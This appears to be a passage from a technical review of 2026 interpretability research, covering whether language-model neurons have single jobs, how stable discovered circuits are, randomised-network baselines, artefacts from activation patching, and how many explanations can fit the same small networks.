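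In the same audit, the share of neurons with one main job could be much lower than the share of poles with one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative, so 100 neurons have 200 poles. If 180 of those poles have one main job, the other 20 could belong to anywhere from 10 to 20 neurons. That leaves 80 to 90 neurons with one main job at each pole, and even these could have two unrelated jobs, one per pole.

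Cammarata classifies about another 7% of the poles as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood. The audits are preliminary, and Cammarata writes that the figures depend on the thresholds chosen, including how strong an activation must be to count. For example, the model's neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, so a rater who includes weaker activations sees a looser theme than a single ship. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. That standard is more lenient than having one main job, so the 97% is not directly comparable to the 90%.

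The figures also depend on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. On this view, the neuron has one job with offshoots. A rater who saw the neuron only after training, when it responded to both "iy" and "do it yourself", might reasonably record two unrelated jobs.

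These cases differ from the arbitrary packing that superposition predicts. If a neuron's jobs are offshoots of one another, knowing one helps a researcher guess the others, which it wouldn't if the network had packed unrelated concepts together. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so almost any two jobs could count as related unless researchers decide in advance how long the chain may be.

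The essay had a mixed reception. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture of the field. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be true, because labelling most neurons falls far short of explaining what billions of weights do with them. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

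### Removing the weak activations

In November, Goodfire published an experimental companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's MLP consists of many smaller MLPs called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

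If the loss were 2.0 before the ablation, for example, that rise would be 0.058, and the geometric mean probability of the right token would fall by about 6%. This is a modest average change, but the damage could still be severe on a few tokens.

The experiment shows that the model needs only a small share of these activations on any one token, but not how many jobs each neuron has. A neuron that fires strongly for Colorado and for the Gospels, and is otherwise inactive, would be very sparse and still have two unrelated jobs.

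Tigges and colleagues therefore counted jobs separately. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. One neuron, for example, mainly represents Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Weighting modes by their effect suits a researcher who wants to know what a neuron usually does, but it is less suitable for finding dangerous behaviour, which may be rare. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

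They then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Prediction.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. Putting these guesses in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover.
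- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% would be less impressive if someone used the descriptions to search ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge misjudges 5% of each kind of passage. It would then flag about 50 passages by mistake for every one it flagged correctly. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a vague description such as "legal language" separates contracts from most other writing even if the neuron responds only to contracts about property.

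The simulation test is harder to pass because it requires the right activation strengths at the right tokens and measures whether the model can use the result. If ablating a neuron does 10 units of damage and at most 8 are recoverable, a score of 73% means recovering about 5.8 of those 8. However, the test covers only strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and their descriptions also predict these activations most precisely.

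This is compatible with the DeepMind result that selective neurons are no more important than others, because Morcos and colleagues compared different neurons, while Tigges and colleagues compared strong and weak activations of the same neuron. Important neurons could be no more selective than unimportant ones on average, even if each neuron's strongest activations are its clearest and most influential.

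### What a neuron adds to the output

The 2023 studies mainly examined which inputs make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. By their count, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that an MLP neuron always adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Context determines only the size and sign of the activation, so a researcher who can translate the vector into words will know what the neuron adds in every context.

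To translate it, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation in roughly these steps:

1. Nudge the residual stream at some layer while the model reads a text.
2. Record how the final layer's stream moves in response.
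3. Average the response over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J, which gives the typical effect of any small change at that layer.
4. Multiply by the output matrix to turn the effect into a score for every token.

For a neuron with output vector w, this gives

token scores = output matrix × J × w

If J left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly. The two can give different scores when later layers transform what the neuron wrote. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, the output matrix takes the score for "John" from the second one, and the neuron writes (1, 0). The logit lens gives "John" a score of 0. But if later layers typically add 0.8 to the second coordinate for every 1 in the first, J turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.8), and the J-lens gives "John" a score of 0.8.

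The method can also reveal steps that a model never writes down. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, gives the example of asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers without writing out any reasoning, but "spiders" appears at the top of the J-lens list.

Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector, which raises the score for "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

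Someone who sorted the neuron's inputs by topic would find computer security and the Bible and call it polysemantic, while someone who looked at its output would find one concept. Both descriptions are correct, because a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs without adding unrelated concepts. Conversely, a neuron that fires only on texts about Colorado might raise the scores of both "Denver" and "spoon", so it would look polysemantic only to someone who examined its outputs.

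The 1% figure is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one job. The figure also depends on the lens. J is an average, so if later layers turn a neuron's vector towards "John" in half of all texts and away from it in the other half, the J-lens will show no effect. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied would also be nearly invisible, since they add so little to the logits directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy values to the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate J for each group, and combines the results with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, so it might also give different readings for some neurons.

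Shone and Dunlap supported their reading of the output vectors with interventions. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier evidence that models spread facts out. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

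Other researchers still treat neurons as mixtures. Turner, Wu and Batson, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026) that each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. The disagreement may be partly about what to count. The "John" neuron always adds the same vector, but that vector helps the model name a hacking tool in one text and an evangelist in another. The neuron has one job if we count the concepts in its output, but two if we count the computations it contributes to.

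Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, also translate neurons' weights into tokens, but they do so in order to take neurons apart. They rely on kurtosis, which measures how far a set of scores is dominated by a few extreme values:

kurtosis = mean of (s − s̄)⁴ / (mean of (s − s̄)²)²

Here s is a token's score and s̄ is the mean. If one token out of 100 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 98. If half the tokens score 1 and the other half −1, it is 1. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons with a single coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis, and they search for rotations of a neuron's weights that produce high kurtosis. Their method needs no text, so there is no dataset to choose. But kurtosis is high when a few tokens dominate, so the method may favour narrow concepts, such as a name, over broad ones, such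 as formal language.

The distinction between inputs and outputs also matters in practice. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons' output vectors to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. This is what we would expect if neurons have cleaner outputs than inputs. A neuron that fires on unrelated texts will raise false alarms as a detector, but those firings don't affect steering, which only adds the neuron's output vector. However, the classifiers' training on labelled examples could also explain their lead, even if there were no difference between inputs and outputs.

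### What changed after 2023?

The reported results went from almost no interpretable neurons to almost all of them in three years, but they aren't repeated measurements of one quantity:

| Study | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Median rating of a neuron, from 0 to 14 | 0 |
| Bills and colleagues | Share of neurons whose description predicts their activations well | About 1.7% |
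| Cammarata | Share of poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Share of expert-neuron activations that researchers can ablate for a 2.9% rise in loss | 92.2% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Share of sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or less |

The models also changed. A one-layer transformer and GPT-2 XL are tiny next to the models of 2026, and they use a different type of neuron. The best evidence that such differences matter comes from image recognition. The most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. Cammarata later found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret in a version with a few standard architectural improvements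 but the same size and training data.

The architecture probably isn't the whole explanation even there, since Cammarata also blames weak interpretability tools for making the late layers look incoherent. Researchers now have a simpler description of the same famous neuron. According to Cammarata, it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

In the same way, tools can make neurons in language models look messier than they are. One tool that Goodfire used interpreted a neuron's response to a token using only the text before that token. It therefore recorded some activations of the *Titanic* neuron as unrelated, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote its descriptions of neurons from examples of text, whereas the agents that Tigges and colleagues used could run experiments on a neuron.

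The two projects also measured different quantities. OpenAI's project and the Goodfire paper both asked a model to simulate a neuron from a description, but the 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions scored well enough, while the 73% is the share of recoverable damage in the range where neurons fire strongly. A set of descriptions could recover 73% of that damage on average and still fail OpenAI's test for many neurons, because the test scores how well simulated activations match the real ones, whether or not the model depends on them.

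To separate these causes, researchers could rate the neurons of Qwen3-32B on the old scale from 0 to 14 and run the new audit on the one-layer transformer. If the older model's neurons still looked incoherent under the new audit, the difference between the models would explain much of the reversal, whereas if they looked coherent, the changes in tools and standards would. At present, the model, tools and standards all change with each large jump in the figures, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

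Theory also gives reasons to expect neurons to differ from the rest of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream but probably not in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

### Do bigger models have cleaner neurons?

Tigges and colleagues took all their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense models, which use every neuron for every token. The study reversed the original question by fixing the acceptable rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model must keep for each token to stay within that limit.

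In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. There is no conflict between these results, because

number needed = total neurons × share needed

The total grew 36-fold and the share shrank to 0.57 times its former value, so the number needed grew by 36 × 0.57, or about 20 times. The group found a falling share and a rising number in all four dense families:

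| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether models get cleaner as they grow therefore depends on the measure, because larger models use a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number of them. The number is more relevant for someone who wants to read through everything that contributed to a prediction. Dividing that number by the model's parameters gives a third measure, which falls in Gemma 3 from about 52,000 neurons per billion parameters to about 11,000 as the model grows. None of these measures shows how many jobs a neuron has. A bigger model might use more neurons per token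 because each one has a narrower job. Cammarata describes this in image models, where one neuron for cars splits into many for particular kinds of car when the network has more capacity.

The fixed budget of 2.9% may also exaggerate the increase. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows them a smaller absolute rise. The budget is 0.087 at a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 at a loss of 2.0. A larger model may have to keep extra neurons to meet this stricter limit. The fall in the share is more convincing because it occurred despite that limit.

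Both teams replaced the ablated activations with zero. Li and Janson's results suggest that well-chosen constants would do less damage. If so, models could need fewer neurons than either team reports. The difference may be small here, because most of the activations the teams removed were already weak.

### Experts, routers and prompts

The 92.2% figure excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is active for every token alongside the experts the router chooses. According to inneratom-ai, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. If the shared expert's neurons count as kept, the model retains about 18% of its active neurons. A shared expert with around 500 neurons would produce this change, since (320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) is 17.8%.

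However, the 18% overstates how many neurons the model needs, because nobody had tried to remove any from the shared expert. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same budget. This is 50% more than the published figure, but the model can still do without 88% of its active neurons on a given token.

A more basic problem is that an expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends to that expert. Suppose a neuron would respond to the name of any month, but the router sends that neuron's expert only tokens about March. The neuron will look like a detector for March only because of how the router selects tokens.

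To test for this, inneratom-ai measured how selective expert neurons are. A neuron is more selective when its strongest activations fall on fewer distinct tokens. The neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router had sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group then sorted the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand.

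The group has not run this check on the model Goodfire studied and cautions against assuming the same result there, because that model's router depends much less on which token it is given. Routing also can't explain Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar, including some with trillions of parameters. For someone interpreting a mixture-of-experts model as it runs, a neuron that only receives tokens about March does work as a March detector. The routing result mainly affects claims about what the neuron has learned by itself.

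Another objection concerns the texts used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers want interpretability largely to predict how models behave in unusual situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove little. The post asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including random patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

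Earlier results partly support this objection. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that an ablation with little effect on familiar strings greatly changed accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A neuron's rare mode might likewise become its main one in a different kind of text. Shone and Dunlap also cite evidence that explanations of a neuron can change with the dataset. The writing test partly answers the objection, since it required new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. But because that text was based on the description, the test shows only that the description is right about one thing that activates the neuron. The neuron may also respond to things the description omits.

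Goodfire does not appear to have published a reply to either post by early December 2026, though the inneratom-ai post had been online for only a week. Cammarata's essay anticipates part of the criticism by calling any single cleanliness score a rough guide and warning against relying on it too heavily. The inneratom-ai group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim. For a fair comparison, they would need to count poles instead of neurons, set a minimum activation strength, and decide beforehand whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are the same thing.

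## When two analyses disagree, is one of them wrong?

Two analyses of the same model can reach different conclusions for at least four reasons, and not all of them involve a mistake:

| Reason | How to test for it | Is one analysis wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| They answer different questions | Run each team's measurement on the other team's model and prompts | Not necessarily, unless a conclusion goes beyond what the team measured |
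| The estimates are noisy | Repeat both analyses on resampled prompts, then on more prompts | Possibly, but nobody can tell which until the estimates settle |
| An intervention puts the model in a state it never reaches | Compare the altered activations with natural ones, and repeat with an intervention that stays closer to them | Yes, if it claims to describe normal operation |
| Several explanations satisfy the same criteria | Find an intervention for which they predict different results | Perhaps neither, but neither is the only explanation |

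A single disagreement can have more than one of these causes.

### Checking that the question is the same

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal, simplify the network in the same way, and either describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by some of the same researchers, makes this more precise. Every analysis involves a set of questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations, and a way to score errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

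L(e) = mean over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

For a circuit's faithfulness score, the permitted explanations are sets of edges, each question is what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and D might be the KL divergence. Two teams that ablate differently are asking different questions, so their best circuits can differ even with unlimited data. Once they agree on the permitted explanations, the questions and D, which explanation has the lowest error is a matter of fact.

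Explanations at different levels of detail don't conflict either. "The model outputs the name that appears only once" and a wiring diagram of 26 heads can both be correct accounts of IOI. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations therefore cannot be unique, since even the circuit counts as a (useless) interpretation of itself.

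Different goals also explain part of the argument over interpretability illusions. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on the grounds that its explanations help researchers predict and control a model. A direction can be useful for control and still misrepresent the mechanism the model normally uses.

When two analyses disagree because they measured different things, each can be right about what it measured and still be wrong in its broader claims. In the dispute over in-context learning, for example, the older loss measurements held up, but the assumption that they tracked few-shot learning did not.

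### How much of a circuit is noise?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much results vary when only the prompts change. They first calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time, for IOI and the greater-than task. They describe the spread by

coefficient of variation = standard deviation across prompts / |mean|

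The coefficient of variation of an edge's effect across prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was often about 0.5. At that value, an edge with a mean effect of 0.10 would typically have effects between about 0.05 and 0.15 on single prompts. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based method, the coefficient often exceeded 1, so the standard deviation was larger than the mean effect.

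Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the coefficient of variation is 0.5, the mean over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5%. But a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, so small errors matter near the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.100 and an edge's true mean effect is 0.102, a 5% standard error will exclude the edge from about a third of the circuits.

To see how often this happens, they drew 100 new datasets for each task by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each dataset. Overlap is again the share of edges two circuits have in common, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

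| Task | Model | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |

Overlap was similar in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap exceeds 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets that standard.

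Some of these circuits, though, disagree with the model on 66% or 80% of prompts. They fail as explanations, so it is not surprising if another search fails in a different way. Poor accuracy can't fully explain the low overlap between circuits, since the greater-than circuits in Llama were much more accurate and still overlapped by only 0.42.

Circuits were more stable when the researchers generated fresh datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than the choice of edges is to resampling. But with fresh datasets, the circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI also fell from 66% to 15%, so the conditions may have differed in other ways.

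Circuits that change with the analysis settings can still have much in common. The researchers varied several settings at once and collected 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small. All 330 excluded the same unneeded edges, which made up over 98% of the model's 32,491. They differed on most of the remaining 464, only a handful of which appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

If two analyses converge as researchers add prompts, their disagreement was probably due to noise, but if they settle on different answers, it had another cause. Méloux and colleagues make the same distinction for unstable circuits, which one would expect if several explanations fit equally well, but which can also result from finite samples and rough approximations.

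### Explanations of untrained networks

A result can be stable and still reveal nothing about what a model has learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situation. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

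*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, a language model from 2018, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would address the correlations, but many false findings would survive because the effects really are larger than chance.

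The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with randomised copies of it instead of with guessing. Researchers run the same analysis on B such copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the test can be cheap. The authors used 100 copies for three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
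|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Most of the effect sizes are large | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Far better | The final layers are significantly better |

Random networks do well because different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The test on places used randomised layers but kept the trained token vectors. A probe on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers preserved or slightly improved it.

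BERT could still represent sentiment, but this probe's accuracy on film reviews is not evidence that it does, because an untrained network would give a similar result.

The choice of randomised network matters too, because randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, whereas randomising one block tests whether that block did. Méloux and colleagues also found explanations in untrained networks, but those networks happened to compute a logic gate. They therefore had a mechanism, so an explanation of it isn't necessarily false.

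More broadly, the paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would report how much error remains, how uncertain the explanation is, and which simpler hypotheses they have ruled out. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to return.

### States that the model never reaches

Interventions can create another kind of artefact. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching produces unnatural activations. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. If patching takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each coordinate's value occurs naturally.

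They found such shifts with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. A shift doesn't undermine a claim about behaviour if it has no effect on later layers, but it does if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive.

Their example is a network with four inputs and three hidden units. The hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative, and the network answers "A" if their outputs add up to more than zero. It receives only four activations:

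- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

The third hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, which is never positive for these activations, so the unit outputs zero. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the network outputs "A". Someone who looked only at the network's output would think they had found how it recognises class A, but the change worked through a unit that normally plays no part in recognising it.

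As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, here (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network then stops answering "A", which they take as confirmation that the effect was an artefact. I am more cautious about this test than they are.

The mixture is the average of the two natural class A activations, and the network never produces it either. The natural activations score 0.25 and 0.5, but their average scores 0. An effect that disappears in this test is suspect, but a sound intervention can also fail it.

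Another approach is to measure how unusual an activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. By default, the library flags activations with D above 2, and treats a flagged patch as a likely artefact if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. A threshold of 2 is sensible for a single number, but if an activation consists of 768 normally distributed numbers, a typical natural one has a D of about √768, or 28, so the default would flag nearly everything. Researchers can avoid this by setting the threshold from held-out natural activations. A large effect is also weak evidence of an artefact, since patching parts of the model that really matter has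 large effects too.

Some artefacts appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the small network, the same patched activation gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others, including contexts where no natural activation would produce it. Testing on new data can therefore help reveal these artefacts. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues found that interventions that were further from natural activations tended to work worse on new classes.

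### Thousands of perfect explanations

Even without noise or artefacts, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. To find out how many, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They listed every possible subnetwork, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that made no errors. For each of these, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations.
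- **Algorithm first.** They took a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They kept only matches that were right every time.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

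As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

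This can't be the result of a loose standard, because every explanation had a perfect score. But many of the explanations differ very little. In another of the paper's XOR networks, two interpretations of a circuit differ only in the output neuron. If r and s are the neurons that feed into it, one interpretation has it compute "not r" and the other "s and not r". These give different results only when r and s are both 0, which no input to this circuit causes. The two interpretations therefore agree on every input, but they still count as separate explanations.

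It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. The largest network tested distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. This implies at least as many for the whole network only if the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a circuit in a language model is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, partly because these models have redundant pathways.

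*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which redundancy lets two different circuits explain the same network. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. When everything outside the circuit is set to zero, a circuit containing only A reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because A and B are interchangeable.

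One more intervention shows which circuit is correct. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but a circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result.

However, A and B always have the same value in normal operation, so this intervention puts the network in a state it would not otherwise reach. It is the right experiment for finding out how the network is wired, but it doesn't determine which node produces the output on ordinary inputs, where either would be enough. Avoiding unnatural states can therefore conflict with finding a unique explanation.

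Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment in mice. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region, the activity that prepares a movement recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both sides. Silencing only one side at a time would not have shown how much each side can compensate for the other.

Two circuits that pass the same test are not always equally good. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the one with the higher faithfulness score can perform worse on new data. In one set of circuits, this happened 24.4% of the time with resampled values and 46.2% with mean values. Researchers can also test whether two circuits are interchangeable. The circuits for common and rare words mostly were, but Mahale reports that those in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not.

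### Do networks have correct units?

Some researchers suspect that there are so many explanations because the field is using the wrong units. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes circuits as made of "concrete, atomic building blocks", like the variables in a computer program. It argues that any satisfying account of a large model's abilities requires a rigorous definition of these blocks. In its strongest form, this view implies that a network runs one particular algorithm on one particular set of variables, and that an analysis in any other units will fail.

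Hu and colleagues argue that the choice of a unit of analysis is itself a hypothesis about how a model is organised. Researchers tend to assume that a model is organised at whatever level their method gave good results, without checking other levels. Evidence from brains and neural networks suggests that they should check. In the prefrontal cortex, task information can still be read from a population of neurons when the individually selective ones are left out. In image models, however, some single neurons have a clear meaning, and changing them changes the output as expected.

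Their remaining principles separate claims that researchers often conflate: that a model contains some information, that it uses the information, what a given part does with it, and how the parts work together. The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of unit. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the heads implementing it changed. In such cases, the algorithm would be a better unit of explanation than the heads.

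The two positions are partly compatible, since a hypothesis about units can be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even someone who believes in a single true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. The positions differ on whether one set of units is right for every purpose, and whether an analysis in the wrong units can still have value.

Evidence for correct units would include different methods and training runs arriving at the same ones, and those units predicting the results of new interventions better than the alternatives do. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, provide some evidence of this kind. They propose that networks represent a sentence as a set of words paired with roles, such as "doctor" with "subject":

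representation = W × Σ (wordᵢ ⊗ roleᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, and W and b are fitted to the network. Replacing networks' own representations with the formula's output changed their behaviour little or not at all, including in seven large language models. Editing the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" could also make the network behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula even worked for words in roles they had never had in the data used to fit it.

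These results are hard to explain if the researchers only imagined the structure. But they don't rule out another, equally good description, and McCoy and colleagues don't argue that an analysis in other units must fail.

Hu and colleagues' position would gain support if the best unit kept changing with the behaviour under study, or if quite different units were equally good for predicting the effects of new interventions. So far the evidence is mixed. Retrained sparse autoencoders recovered many, but not all, of the same features, which suggests that the recovered features reflect something in the model.

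An analysis can be useful even if its units are imperfect. Attention heads often do several jobs, so they are poor candidates for atomic building blocks. Yet Makelov and colleagues used the earlier circuit of attention heads to decide where to look for the direction that encodes the order of the names in IOI, and they found it there.

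## How far does one conclusion move across all defensible choices?

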